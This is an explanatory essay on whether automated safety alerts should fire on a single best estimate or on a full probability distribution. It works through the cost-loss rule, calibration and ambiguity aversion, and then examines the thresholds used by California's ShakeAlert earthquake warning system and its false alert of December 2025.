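# Should automated safety actions be triggered by a single best estimate or by the full range of uncertainty?

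## When a single number is enough to act on, and when it is not

Many safety systems act on predictions without waiting for a person. Control software slows trains when sensors near a fault detect the first waves of an earthquake, hospital software pages a nurse when a patient's readings suggest an infection, and phone networks carry flood alerts to people who have minutes or hours to move. Each system has a trigger, a rule that turns a prediction into an action. Some triggers use a point estimate, which is a single best value for an unknown quantity, such as a magnitude of 5.9, without its likely error. Others use a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for every value the quantity might take. The event probability is the share of that distribution in which the harmful event happens.

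Suppose a highway engineer has to decide one evening whether to send out the gritting lorries, and the forecast low for the night is 1 °C. Ice forms at 0 °C, so that is the damage threshold, the level at which harm begins. An engineer who uses only the point estimate leaves the lorries in the depot. But the chance of ice also depends on how uncertain the forecast is. On a still, settled evening, the forecaster's errors might have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of half a degree; with a front coming through, it might be three degrees. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the same 1 °C forecast means about a 2% chance of ice on the first night and about 37% on the second.

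Probabilities like these help only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Ice should form on about one in five of the nights when the forecaster gives a 20% chance of it. Checking this takes a record of many such nights, because one night's outcome is not enough to judge the 20% forecast.

Weather centres mostly get their probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts run with varied starting conditions or model settings. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, computes the event probability as the fraction of ensemble members whose rain rate reaches a given threshold. It treats a single forecast as an ensemble with one member, so the probability can only be 0 or 1. Anyone who sets a trigger to fire when a point estimate crosses the damage threshold is likewise treating the best guess as certain.

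### The cost-loss rule

The standard answer to how probable an event must be before action makes sense comes from the economics of weather forecasts and is about a century old. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström, while *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, credits a 1952 paper by Thompson.

Let protective action cost C, and let it fully prevent a loss L that would otherwise follow if the event happened. Write q for the event probability. Someone who acts pays C whatever happens. Someone who does not act pays L with probability q and nothing the rest of the time, which comes to qL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than qL, that is, when

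q > C/L.

The quantity on the right is the cost-loss ratio. If protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, the user should act on any probability above 10%. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) reaches the same rule for an organiser deciding whether to cancel an outdoor event. It adds that if cancelling costs more than the bad weather would, the organiser should not cancel, however likely bad weather is.

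Richardson lists ratios that earlier researchers had worked out for real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for aircraft fuel loading, and 0.125 for gritting roads. At 0.125, the highway engineer should send the lorries out only on the unsettled night. All of these ratios are well below one half, the ratio implied by the simplest kind of point trigger. If errors are symmetrical, the best estimate lies beyond the damage threshold exactly when the event probability is above 50%, so a system that acts only then suits a user for whom protection costs half as much as the disaster. Few users are in that position, and its designers may not have meant to choose that ratio.

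The mismatch shows up in Richardson's analysis of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The forecasts were for more than 1 mm of rain in a day, five days ahead, in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Richardson scored their value from 0, for a user who knows only how often it rains, to 1, for a user with perfect forecasts. A single forecast scored up to 0.4 for users with cost-loss ratios near 0.3, but had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble's probabilities, with each user acting at their own ratio, were worth more to every user and useful to a much wider range of them. Some of that gain may not have come from the ensemble's spread, because its users could each choose a threshold, while the single forecast counted as a warning only when it predicted more than 1 mm. Cautious users of the single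 forecast might have closed some of the gap by acting on a smaller predicted amount of rain.

### When moving the threshold is enough

A designer who fears missed events can set the alert threshold, the predicted level at which a system acts, below the damage threshold. Whether this works depends on whether the spread of the forecast changes from one case to the next.

Suppose a hazard does damage above a level of 10, acting costs 10, and the loss is 100, so C/L is 0.1. Two forecasts both have normally distributed errors.

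| | Best estimate | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 10 | Expected loss without action | Cost of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 6 | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 10 |
| Forecast B | 5 | 5 | 0.16 | 16 | 10 |

Only B warrants action, although A has the higher best estimate. The system will respond to B only if the designer lowers the alert threshold to 5, and it will then also act on A, spending 10 to avoid an expected loss of 0.003. Keeping the threshold above 6 avoids that waste but misses B. No threshold on the best estimate handles both forecasts correctly.

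Now suppose that the spread never varies. The event probability then rises and falls with the best estimate and with nothing else, so "act when the probability exceeds C/L" and "act when the best estimate exceeds some fixed level" pick out the same cases. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the level is

alert threshold = damage threshold − zσ,

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of C/L above it. For C/L = 0.1, z is 1.28. If σ is always 1, the system should act at 8.7; if σ is always 5, it should act at 3.6. A system that compares the best estimate with the right one of these numbers will take the same action every time as a system that computes the full distribution. The errors need not even be normal, so long as they have the same shape and width in every case. An engineer who knows this and has a steady forecast loses nothing by using a point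 trigger, and gains a simpler one.

*How to use early warning information*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis on earthquakes, applies the same relation to shaking at a user's site. If damage would cost 1.5 times as much as protection, the critical probability is two thirds, and it can be right to do nothing even when the predicted shaking is above the damaging level. If damage would cost five times as much, the critical probability is 0.2, and it can be right to act even when the predicted shaking is below that level. The spread is wide at first, while the earthquake's size and location are still unclear, and narrows as more stations report, to a minimum of about a factor of two (0.3 on a logarithmic scale). At that minimum, a user with a critical probability of 0.2 should act once predicted shaking reaches about 56% of the damaging level. With a spread of a factor of ten, the same user should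 act at about 14%. An alert threshold chosen for late forecasts would therefore be much too high for early ones.

The same chapter assumes that a user will not act while the spread exceeds some limit. This condition can conflict with the cost-loss rule, though designers may find it prudent. In forecast B, the wide spread is the only reason to act, and a system that waited for a more confident forecast would leave the user with an expected loss of 16 to avoid spending 10. A wide spread does not always favor action, because it raises the event probability when the best estimate is below the damage threshold but lowers it when the best estimate is above.

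### One number, but which one

Every trigger ends up comparing one number with one threshold. Richardson points out that a probability forecast becomes a yes/no forecast once the user picks a probability threshold. For a yes/no event with fixed costs, the event probability q is enough to act on, and two distributions with the same q justify the same action however much they differ elsewhere. But q cannot be worked out from a best estimate unless the spread is already known.

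The number can also be a quantile, which is the value that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows that a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 who acts whenever the 90% quantile passes the damage threshold will make the same choices as one who compares the event probability with 0.1. In the example above, the 90% quantile is 7.3 for forecast A and 11.4 for forecast B, so again only B warrants action. A flood manager may well find "there is a one in ten chance of the river going above 11.4" easier to use than a probability. But the right quantile differs from user to user, so one broadcast number cannot serve users with very different cost-loss ratios. The Caltech chapter gives the example of stopping lifts at the nearest floor, which costs very little compared with the damage it prevents, and suggests that the cost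 and the damage might be much closer for shutting down a nuclear power plant.

A single number is not enough when the loss grows with the severity of the event, or when there are more than two possible actions. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) gives an example of each. In its frost example, damage to unprotected plants sets in gradually over a range of 3 °C. In its wind power example, a supplier chooses among eleven actions, most of which are different amounts of power to promise. The general rule in such cases is to calculate the expected cost of each action over the whole distribution and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. This reduces to the cost-loss rule when there are two actions and two outcomes.

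Its other assumptions also matter. One is that acting prevents the whole loss, which few protective actions do. Richardson shows that the cost of action should be divided by only the part of the loss that the action can prevent. If closing a floodgate saves only half of what is at stake, C/L in the example becomes 10/50 and the critical probability doubles to 20%, so forecast B's 16% no longer justifies closing the gate.

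Risk aversion, by contrast, can justify acting at a lower probability. The rule minimises the average loss over many occasions, but some users could not survive one bad loss. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, simulates a month of daily warnings for an event that happens on one day in thirty. He uses a cost-loss ratio of one tenth, which he calls typical for users of weather warnings. The average monthly loss was lowest when the system raised false alarms on 8% of the days without an event. Large monthly losses, measured by a high quantile of the total, were smallest at 23%. A designer most concerned with avoiding ruinous months can therefore defend nearly three times as many false alarms, provided that people keep responding to them, as the model assumes.

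### Why the probability must be calibrated

The cost-loss rule treats the stated probability as accurate. Suppose that events to which a system assigns 16% in fact happen 5% of the time. Acting on forecast B then costs 10 to avoid an average loss of 5, so the trigger makes the wrong choice even if its threshold is correct. Richardson's remedy is to replace the stated probability with the frequency observed in past cases, so that a forecast of 16% is read as 5%. This requires enough past cases of the same kind to establish the true frequency, and there may be very few for rare disasters.

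Small ensembles are also a problem for users with low cost-loss ratios, who have the most to lose relative to the cost of protection. With 50 members, the smallest nonzero probability that a simple count can produce is 2%, which is too coarse for a user whose ratio is 0.01. In an idealised study, Richardson found little gain beyond 30 to 50 members when users' ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but potential gains up to several hundred members for a rare event and users with low ratios.

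Calibration is not sufficient either. In a town where ice forms on one winter night in ten, a forecaster who says "10%" every evening is perfectly calibrated but helps no one. Forecasters therefore also want sharpness, meaning distributions as narrow as the evidence allows. A forecast that is both calibrated and sharp when measured over all conditions can still lead a user to poor decisions. Raeth and Ludwig compared two 50-member ensembles for Europe in 2021, one from a conventional weather model and one from a machine-learning model. The two ensembles had similar standard scores for temperature fifteen days ahead. In the simulated frost decisions, choosing the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 15% for hardy crops and raised them by up to 11% for sensitive ones. These percentages deserve little weight, because the test covered one year, used invented cost functions, and checked each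 model against a different record of the weather. But the mechanism applies generally, because forecast errors hurt a user only where they move the event probability across that user's threshold, while an average score counts errors over the whole range. Raeth and Ludwig propose checking whether the costs a forecast leads a user to expect match the costs the user then incurs, a property known as decision calibration.

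### Uncertainty about the probability

So far q has been a single figure, but often q is itself uncertain. One plausible model may give 2% and another 18%, with no evidence available to decide between them. This uncertainty comes from ignorance, which differs from chance. A fair die has a one in six chance of showing a six, and studying the die won't improve that prediction. If someone may have loaded the die, we are also ignorant of its odds, and a few hundred throws would remove that ignorance. Most predictive distributions include both ignorance and chance. In the earthquake chapter, the uncertainty about magnitude and location shrinks as data arrive, while the scatter in how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance does not shrink during the earthquake. Even that scatter is partly ignorance, since the chapter suggests that a user could reduce it by installing a station on site and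 studying its records. What counts as chance depends on what the model includes and how much time there is to learn more.

When a system must choose at once and aims to minimise expected loss, uncertainty about q does not change the decision as long as the average stays the same. Suppose C is 12 and L is 100, so that the critical probability is 12%. If q is known to be 10%, not acting has an expected loss of 10 and acting has a loss of 12, so the system should not act. If q is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, the average is still 10%, so the expected losses are the same and the system should still not act.

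A free test that reveals the true q before the choice would help only in the second situation. In the first, there is nothing to reveal, and the expected loss stays at 10. In the second, half the time the test shows 2%, the system does nothing, and the expected loss is 2. The other half, it shows 18%, the system acts, and the loss is 12. The average is 7, so the test reduces the expected loss by 3. Decision theorists call this reduction the value of information. It depends on whether the plausible probabilities fall on both sides of C/L. If the two candidates had been 9% and 11%, the system would have done nothing in either case, and the test would have had no value.

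Waiting is the most common such test, but it usually has a cost. If the cost of acting rises from 12 while the system waits, waiting is still the better choice in the example as long as the cost stays below 18. Jewson and colleagues study this problem through the organiser of a Saturday event, who can cancel cheaply on Thursday, at greater expense on Friday, or not at all. To decide on Thursday, the organiser needs to know both the probability of rain and how much that probability is likely to change by Friday, which requires what they call probabilities of probabilities. On real temperature forecasts, their method led to better decisions overall than three simpler schemes, although the best of those schemes beat it for some settings. Earthquake warning is a simpler case, because stopping a lift a few seconds early brings no extra benefit. The Caltech chapter concludes that a user should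 wait for updates until the time left equals the time the action takes, and then decide.

Deferral, which means passing the case to a person or another system, can serve as a protective action or as a way to get more information. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine several probability estimates, treats review as a protective action that should be taken when an answer's probability of being faulty exceeds C/L, where C is the loss from a review and L is the loss from releasing a faulty answer. That makes sense if reviewers reliably catch the faults. When the purpose is to get information, a reviewer is worth consulting only if he or she can tell a 2% case from an 18% case. A doctor who sees the same readings as the software and has nothing to add cannot do that, however uncertain the software's estimate is.

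### Acting on the worst plausible probability

Some decision theorists reject the claim that ignorance does not affect the immediate choice. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) is the classic statement of this objection. It challenges Leonard Savage's theory, in which a rational person acts as if every uncertain event had a definite probability. Imagine two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in an unknown proportion. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but for either colour they prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture. No assignment of probabilities fits those choices, because red and black cannot both be less than 50% likely in the second urn. Ellsberg attributed the preference to ambiguity, which depends on the amount, reliability and agreement of the information behind a probability.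 He reported that many thoughtful people, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, kept to their choices after seeing the conflict with the axioms.

Ellsberg offered a rule to describe such people. It ranks each act by a weighted average of its expected result on the best estimate of the probabilities and its expected result on the worst reasonable ones. The weight on the best estimate is the decision-maker's confidence in it. With C = 12 and L = 100, inaction has an expected loss of 10 on the best estimate and 18 on the worst, while action costs 12 either way. The rule therefore recommends action when confidence in the best estimate is below three quarters. When q is known to be 10%, the expected loss from inaction is 10 on both measures, so the rule recommends inaction. The expected-loss calculation treats these two situations alike because it uses only the best estimate.

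Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, went further and dropped the best estimate. Their decision-maker holds a set of plausible probabilities and judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. They proved that a person chooses in this way if and only if their preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. The list weakens a standard independence axiom and adds a taste for hedging, so that a mixture of two equally good acts is never worse than either. The theorem shows what the rule commits its user to, but not that anyone ought to accept the axioms. In the example, the worst plausible probability is 18%, so inaction counts as a loss of 18 and the system acts.

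Defenders of expected utility object that this counts the same danger twice, because the average of 10% already includes the 18% model, weighted by the evidence for it. Ellsberg imagined an exasperated defender of Savage asking, "Why are you double-counting the 'worst' possibilities?" He answered that the average may rest on very little evidence, and that when the stakes are high a sensible person may prefer an act whose expected result depends less on a guess. He saw no obvious reason to believe that such a person would do worse in the long run.

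For an automated system, the long-run cost depends on whether the uncertainty is shared between cases. Suppose the system faces the 2%-or-18% choice a thousand times. If each case independently has an even chance of being either risk, never acting costs about 10,000 in total and always acting costs 12,000, so the cautious rule wastes about 2,000. If all thousand estimates come from one flawed model, the errors don't average out, and never acting has an even chance of costing about 2,000 or about 18,000. A defender of expected utility can agree that this is alarming and include an aversion to very large totals in the utilities, which can justify paying 12,000 to avoid a one in two chance of 18,000. The defender can add that the uncertainty should not last, because after a hundred cases the system's operators would have seen roughly two events or roughly eighteen, and could tell which risk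 they faced.

Another difficulty with the worst-plausible-probability rule is that its decisions depend on where the range of plausible probabilities ends. With a range of 2% to 18%, the system in the example acts. It would not act if the upper end were 11%, and it would act in every case, whatever the forecast, if every probability up to 100% counted as plausible. The rule also does not always favour protective action. If the loss from an evacuation could be anywhere from 12 to 30 because people could be hurt on the roads, its worst case is worse than that of staying put, and the rule recommends staying. Ellsberg noticed this bias towards familiar courses of action. The case for his rule is strongest where events are too rare for operators to learn from them, one model's error would affect every decision at once, and nobody can justify treating 2% and 18% as equally likely. Where there is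 a long record of similar cases, operators can check that assumption against it, and the average of 10% is the better guide.

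## ShakeAlert: earthquake alerts drawn from the median expected shaking

ShakeAlert is the earthquake early warning system for California, Oregon and Washington. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs it with several universities and state agencies, and it has sent public alerts in California since October 2019 and in the other two states since 2021. It detects earthquakes that have already begun, rather than predicting them, and sends alerts that can arrive before the shaking. Nobody has time to check an alert before it goes out, so the choice of trigger matters a great deal. ShakeAlert uses a point estimate as its trigger. The software calculates the median expected shaking at each place and alerts the places where it passes a set level.

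### From the first waves to the phone

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves, which seldom do much harm, and slower S-waves, which do most of the damage. ShakeAlert uses the P-waves to warn of the S-waves. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that went live in March 2024. The software uses data from about 1,400 seismic stations and about 950 satellite-positioning stations that record how far the ground has moved.

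An algorithm called EPIC almost always makes the first detection. It needs P-waves from at least four stations, and where stations are dense it usually estimates a location and magnitude four to six seconds after the earthquake starts. A second algorithm, FinDer, fits a line to the pattern of strong shaking, so it can track a fault as it continues to break. A third uses satellite measurements of ground position to estimate the magnitude of very large earthquakes. The software enters their combined results into a ground-motion equation, a formula fitted to past earthquakes that gives the median shaking at each distance. Half of comparable sites should shake harder than the median.

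An earthquake has one magnitude, but its effects vary from place to place, and intensity describes the effects at one place. On the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale, level 3 is weak and may feel like a truck going by, 4 is light, 5 is moderate and 6 is strong. ShakeAlert mainly aims to warn people before shaking of level 6 or higher arrives.

The software draws a polygon around the area where it expects each intensity. The polygon for MMI 4 extends to the distance at which the median expected intensity is 3.5, and the other polygons use the same rounding. Licensed partners then pass alerts to phones or machinery, usually within half a second to five seconds, though some routes take longer. The State of California's *Earthquake Warning California* lists the current thresholds for the MyShake phone app and for Wireless Emergency Alerts, which also carry alerts about missing children.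 McGuire and colleagues list the thresholds for Android phones, which have a quiet notification and a loud one.

| Route | Minimum magnitude | Alert area | Median shaking at the edge | Chance of strong shaking at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyShake; Android quiet notification | 4.5 | MMI 3 | 2.5 | below 0.2% |
| Wireless Emergency Alerts | 5.0 | MMI 4 | 3.5 | 0.4% to 2% |
| Android loud alert | 4.5 | MMI 5 | 4.5 | 9% to 16% |

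The last column gives the probability of strong shaking, defined as intensity 5.5 or above. It assumes that prediction errors are normally distributed, with the standard deviation of between 0.75 and 1 intensity unit that McGuire and colleagues found when they compared predicted with recorded shaking. Someone at the edge of a Wireless Emergency Alert area therefore gets a warning when the probability of strong shaking is roughly one in 260 to one in 44. Crouching under a table at that probability is sensible if it does about a hundredth of the harm it would prevent in strong shaking. The USGS has ended up with something close to a low probability threshold, although ShakeAlert doesn't calculate these probabilities.

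### What a perfect system would still miss

A simulation in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) shows most clearly why the level is set so low. The simulated system receives an earthquake's final magnitude and extent the moment the earthquake begins, and it always calculates the right median shaking. The only remaining uncertainty is how far the shaking at a given site will depart from that median. In records of real earthquakes, this scatter has a standard deviation of about a factor of two.

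Shaking is measured here by peak ground acceleration, the greatest acceleration the ground reaches, as a percentage of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Light shaking is roughly 2%g and very strong shaking roughly 20%g. One set of simulated earthquakes covered 480,000 years and more than 40 million ruptures, as felt in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield. Another, the uniform catalog, placed ten million earthquakes at random. For each earthquake, the simulations calculated the median expected shaking at the user's site, drew an "actual" value from the scatter around that median, and checked whether the system had been right to alert.

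The alert threshold was at first equal to the damage threshold, so the system acted when the event probability passed 50%. For a user who suffers damage at 20%g, the uniform catalog gave 63% missed alerts, 25% correct alerts and about 12% false alerts. These shares exclude the many small or distant earthquakes for which the system rightly did nothing. The proportions were similar for the four cities. At a damage threshold of 2%g, missed and correct alerts were about equally common, and missed alerts became more common than correct ones as the threshold rose.

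Even a system with a perfect median misses many damaging shakes, because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. Each step down of one magnitude unit brings about ten times as many earthquakes, but on the scaling that Minson and colleagues cite, it only halves the median shaking at a given distance. An earthquake with a median of exactly 20%g at the user's site, the threshold for damage, has an even chance of doing damage there. For each such earthquake, there are about ten that are one unit smaller, with a median of 10%g, and each of those has a 16% chance of exceeding 20%g. Together, those ten should cause about 1.6 damaging shakes, but the system sends no alert for any of them. Its forecasts are calibrated throughout, so these misses result from the decision to wait for a 50% chance of damage.

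The outcome depends heavily on the alert threshold. The table shows results for two users who both suffer damage at 20%g. For one, preventable damage costs 100 times as much as the protective action. The other, an example from the paper, is a printer who would lose $1,000 if the presses jammed and $200 by stopping them in time.

| Acts when probability exceeds | Equivalent median | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Cost cut, damage 100 times action | Cost cut, damage 5 times action |
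|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48.6%g | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 20%g | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 8.2%g | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 6.4%g | about 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

Minson and colleagues report the savings of 28% and 80%. The other savings, and the 84%, come from putting their published rates into their formula,

cost reduction = [1 − (f + 1)/r] / (m + 1),

where f is the number of false alerts for each correct one, m is the number of missed alerts for each correct one, and r is the cost of damage divided by the cost of action. This r is the cost-loss ratio turned upside down, so r = 100 means C/L = 0.01 and r = 5 means C/L = 0.2. The user with r = 100 does far better at 0.05 than at 0.5, though nearly four in five alerts are then false, and by the cost-loss rule should go lower still, to 0.01. The printer loses almost the whole benefit at 0.05, because stopping the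 presses for nothing soon eats up what the correct alerts save. Even flawless alerts could not cut the printer's costs by more than 80%, since every real earthquake would still cost $200. For a nuclear power plant, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million, the paper doubts that early warning is much use.

The scatter in the simulation is always a factor of two, so a lower threshold on the median triggers the same alerts as the full distribution would. This holds for any forecast with a constant spread. Shaking has a 5% chance of exceeding a level 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so a 5% chance of exceeding 20%g corresponds to a median of 20%g divided by 2 to the power 1.645, or 6.4%g.

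A real system does not have that constant spread, because its estimates of the earthquake contain errors. For a magnitude 6 earthquake 20 km away, Minson and colleagues calculate that the predicted acceleration would be below 4%g if the magnitude were underestimated by half a unit and above 10%g if it were overestimated by the same amount. If such errors widened the total scatter to a factor of three, the median corresponding to a 5% chance would fall from 6.4%g to 3.3%g.

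### Lower thresholds in practice

Saunders, Minson and Baltay (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, used the argument to advise ShakeAlert. They pointed out that its method for drawing alert areas did not account for variability in shaking. If the USGS wanted to alert everyone who would feel a given intensity, an area drawn at that same intensity would be too small, even when the magnitude and location were right. They used maps of the shaking in 143 past earthquakes, of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3, to find better alert thresholds for target intensities between 4 and 6. Their best thresholds covered as many of the target places as possible while keeping most of the extra alerts to places where people would probably still feel some shaking. They call these extra alerts "precautionary" instead of false, which is reasonable when a real earthquake turns out weaker than it might have been.

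Version 3 still draws its polygons from the median, the practice they criticised. McGuire and colleagues mention "probabilistic formulations beyond the median" only as a possibility for later. The software does estimate some of its own uncertainty. EPIC's error estimate for magnitude shrinks as more stations report, while FinDer's stays fixed at half a magnitude unit because a full assessment would take too long. But the software uses these estimates to weight the magnitudes, and its final shaking estimate is a median without a spread. The partners compensate by using low thresholds, as Saunders and colleagues recommended.

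Those thresholds are also justified by timing, which has little to do with scatter. An earthquake takes time to grow, and the magnitude estimate grows with it, so a system that waits until it expects strong shaking will often alert too late. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) derived this limit from simple seismological relationships in *The limits of earthquake early warning*. In ShakeAlert, the MMI 4 area reaches 100 km from the epicenter once the estimated magnitude is 5.6, while the MMI 5 area doesn't reach that far until about 6.7, which typically takes another five to ten seconds. In a replay of the magnitude 7.1 Kumamoto earthquake of 2016 in Japan, alerting the MMI 4 area gave some places that later shook strongly 20 to 40 seconds of warning, compared with 15 to 20 seconds at best from alerting the MMI 5 area. Dropping to the floor and taking cover takes 5 to 15 seconds. So even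 a designer who knew the event probability exactly would have reason to act early, while it was still low.

The drawback is a very large alert area. For a magnitude 7.0 earthquake, the MMI 4 polygon extends about 300 km, and most people in it are in no danger. On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County set off well over a million alerts, many of them to people in the San Francisco Bay Area who felt nothing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026). McGuire and colleagues think ShakeAlert could raise its minimum magnitude to about 5.5, since the first estimate in a large earthquake is nearly always above that. This would remove many alerts for harmless earthquakes with little loss of warning time.

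A better approach is to take distance into account. People far from the epicenter have longer before the shaking arrives, so they can wait for a better estimate, as recommended in the Caltech chapter. ShakeAlert has a crude version of this called the Alert Pause. For the first five seconds after the initial alert, no alert area may extend beyond 100 km. After that, the latest estimate determines the area. When an earthquake struck near Prattville, California, in May 2023, the first estimate was magnitude 6.4, but it dropped to 5.5 within five seconds. The pause prevented unnecessary Wireless Emergency Alerts in Sacramento. In effect, it treats early estimates as less certain than later ones, but it uses fixed time and distance limits instead of calculating how uncertain each estimate is.

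First estimates can be wrong by much more than that. In August 2026, a warning network in Sichuan, China, estimated an earthquake at magnitude 7.7 five seconds after it began, 6.4 a second later and 3.7 a second after that. The true magnitude was 4.7, and Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reported that many people who received the first alert panicked. That October, Japan's system sent out a mistaken forecast of magnitude 9.9, which AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026) reported took eight minutes to withdraw. An earlier version of ShakeAlert's EPIC allowed estimates up to magnitude 10, but ShakeAlert now caps them below 7.5 because a few seconds of P-waves are not enough to support a larger estimate.

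### An alert with no earthquake

Shortly after eight in the morning on 4 December 2025, phones in Nevada and as far away as San Francisco, California, received alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake east of Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. The automatic summary that ShakeAlert (2025) produced five minutes later still listed moderate shaking for Carson City, light shaking for Reno and weak shaking for Sacramento.

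USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five stations near the state border. Three produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data centers. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, adds that a failing power system at one station contributed. The article quotes Angie Lux, a project scientist, who said the software should have thrown out the bad data. The software had safeguards for such signals, but the USGS concedes that they "proved insufficient in this case". Lux said this was the system's first mistaken alert since public alerting began in 2019.

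A lower or higher intensity threshold would have been beside the point, and so would a better estimate of the scatter in shaking. Every figure that ShakeAlert calculates takes for granted that an earthquake is happening. A probability trigger built from the same parts would have made the same assumption and given Carson City a confident, and worthless, probability of strong shaking. What it would have needed is one more factor:

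chance of strong shaking = chance that the earthquake is real × chance of strong shaking if it is.

Suppose the software had put the chance of a real earthquake at 10%. With the error of 0.75 intensity units used earlier, the chance of strong shaking if the earthquake was real was about 25% in Carson City and 2.3% in Reno. The overall chances would then be 2.5% and 0.2%. A person who should take cover at anything above 1% would still do so in Carson City but not in Reno. The alert would have been justified in Reno only if the earthquake was at least 44% likely to be real. A good probability trigger might well have sent this false alert too, but to far fewer people.

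That extra factor is difficult to estimate. The rule that at least four stations must report is a rough substitute for it, based on the reasoning that several stations will rarely go wrong at once. This works if they fail independently. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of giving a false reading in the same few seconds. The probability of five independent failures is then one in a thousand trillion. But if a single fault, itself a one in a thousand event, can produce three of the five readings, the probability rises to one in a billion, a million times higher. In December three of the readings did share a cause. Software with a record of which stations depend on the same communications link could count those stations as one.

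Stations that detect nothing also provide evidence. A real magnitude 5.7 earthquake east of Carson City a year earlier had 31 stations behind its final message, compared with five for the false one (ShakeAlert, 2024). The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 31 stations had accumulated over 36 seconds and the first message had gone out after 16. Still, a system could send an early alert close to the supposed epicenter and hold back distant alerts until it could check whether more stations had detected shaking. The Alert Pause was built to protect distant cities when new data lower an overestimate, not to wait for more stations, and on 4 December the estimate stayed at 5.9 from the first message to the last. The USGS says it is changing how the software recognises false triggers, while keeping the requirement for very fast detection.

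Engineers have little past experience for calibrating such a probability. ShakeAlert sent 41 public alerts in its first four years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025), and only one alert in its history was sent when there was no earthquake. Engineers could learn more from the many more cases in which a few stations triggered falsely and the software correctly sent no alert.

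### What a false alarm costs

Minson and colleagues charge a false alert with the cost of the action and nothing else. For someone who spends half a minute under a desk, that is close to zero. The larger worry is that people who have ducked for nothing will ignore the next alert or turn alerts off. Suppose each false alert also costs T in lost trust. Acting then costs C + (1 − q)T on average, not acting still costs qL, and the critical probability becomes

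(C + T)/(L + T).

With C = 1 and L = 100, the probability of damaging shaking above which an alert is worthwhile is 1% if false alerts do not reduce trust, about 6% when T is 5, and 17.5% when T is 20. For a user who suffers damage at 20%g, with scatter of a factor of two, the corresponding alert thresholds are 4.0%g, 6.7%g and 10.5%g. So even if a false alert did twenty times as much harm through lost trust as through the interruption, the system should alert at about half the damaging level. Missed alerts can also reduce trust, which lowers the threshold. Stone (2023), in *If you didn't get a MyShake app alert*, found people complaining online that they had received no alert on their phones when a magnitude 4.5 earthquake shook the area around Hollister, California, in 2023.

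Nobody has a good figure for T. Minson and colleagues call a user "false-alert-tolerant" if the user's damage costs much more than the action, regardless of how patient the user is with false alerts. They acknowledged in 2019 that no robust research showed what the public wanted from early warning. In 2025, McGuire and colleagues still described the effects of "alert fatigue" in earthquake warning as not well understood, and the study they cited for the danger was about tornado warnings.

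The available evidence that people tolerate unnecessary alerts is indirect. Robert de Groot of the USGS defended the Mendocino alerts of June 2026 as good practice for a major earthquake, and Minson and colleagues had also suggested that false alerts might serve as drills. That is plausible, but it comes from people who work on early warning, not from the people who received the alerts. California reports more than four million downloads of MyShake, but that figure doesn't measure how many people have since deleted or silenced the app. A useful study would follow the same users before and after an unnecessary alert and record whether they kept alerts on and whether they took cover the next time.

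It should also distinguish precautionary alerts from alerts with no earthquake behind them. People who get a precautionary alert can learn within minutes that the ground did shake somewhere, and can truthfully be told that their area was at the edge. No such explanation was possible for the December alert, which had political consequences within days. Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress from California, wrote to the director of the USGS to ask what safeguards existed, and called the accuracy of alerts essential for public confidence. Governor Gavin Newsom linked the error to federal funding cuts, and the Interior Department replied that the cause was purely technical. It is unknown whether the episode made residents less likely to respond to a later alert. But the reaction suggests that T is much larger for an earthquake that never happened than for a weak one,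 in which case the USGS has more to gain from checking that an earthquake is real than from shrinking the areas it alerts for real ones.

The trade-off is different for automated equipment, which keeps responding after repeated false alerts. When a lift stops at the nearest floor, a false alert causes only an interruption, unless the building's manager gets fed up and disconnects the controller. An interruption can be trivial for a lift but considerable for a production line or a railway. ShakeAlert's partners may choose their own trigger within limits that the USGS sets, and at present they act at predicted intensities from 2.5 to 5.5. A partner who knows what a stoppage costs can pick a sensible level in that range, but has to guess how uncertain any particular forecast is, because ShakeAlert sends only the median estimate of shaking.

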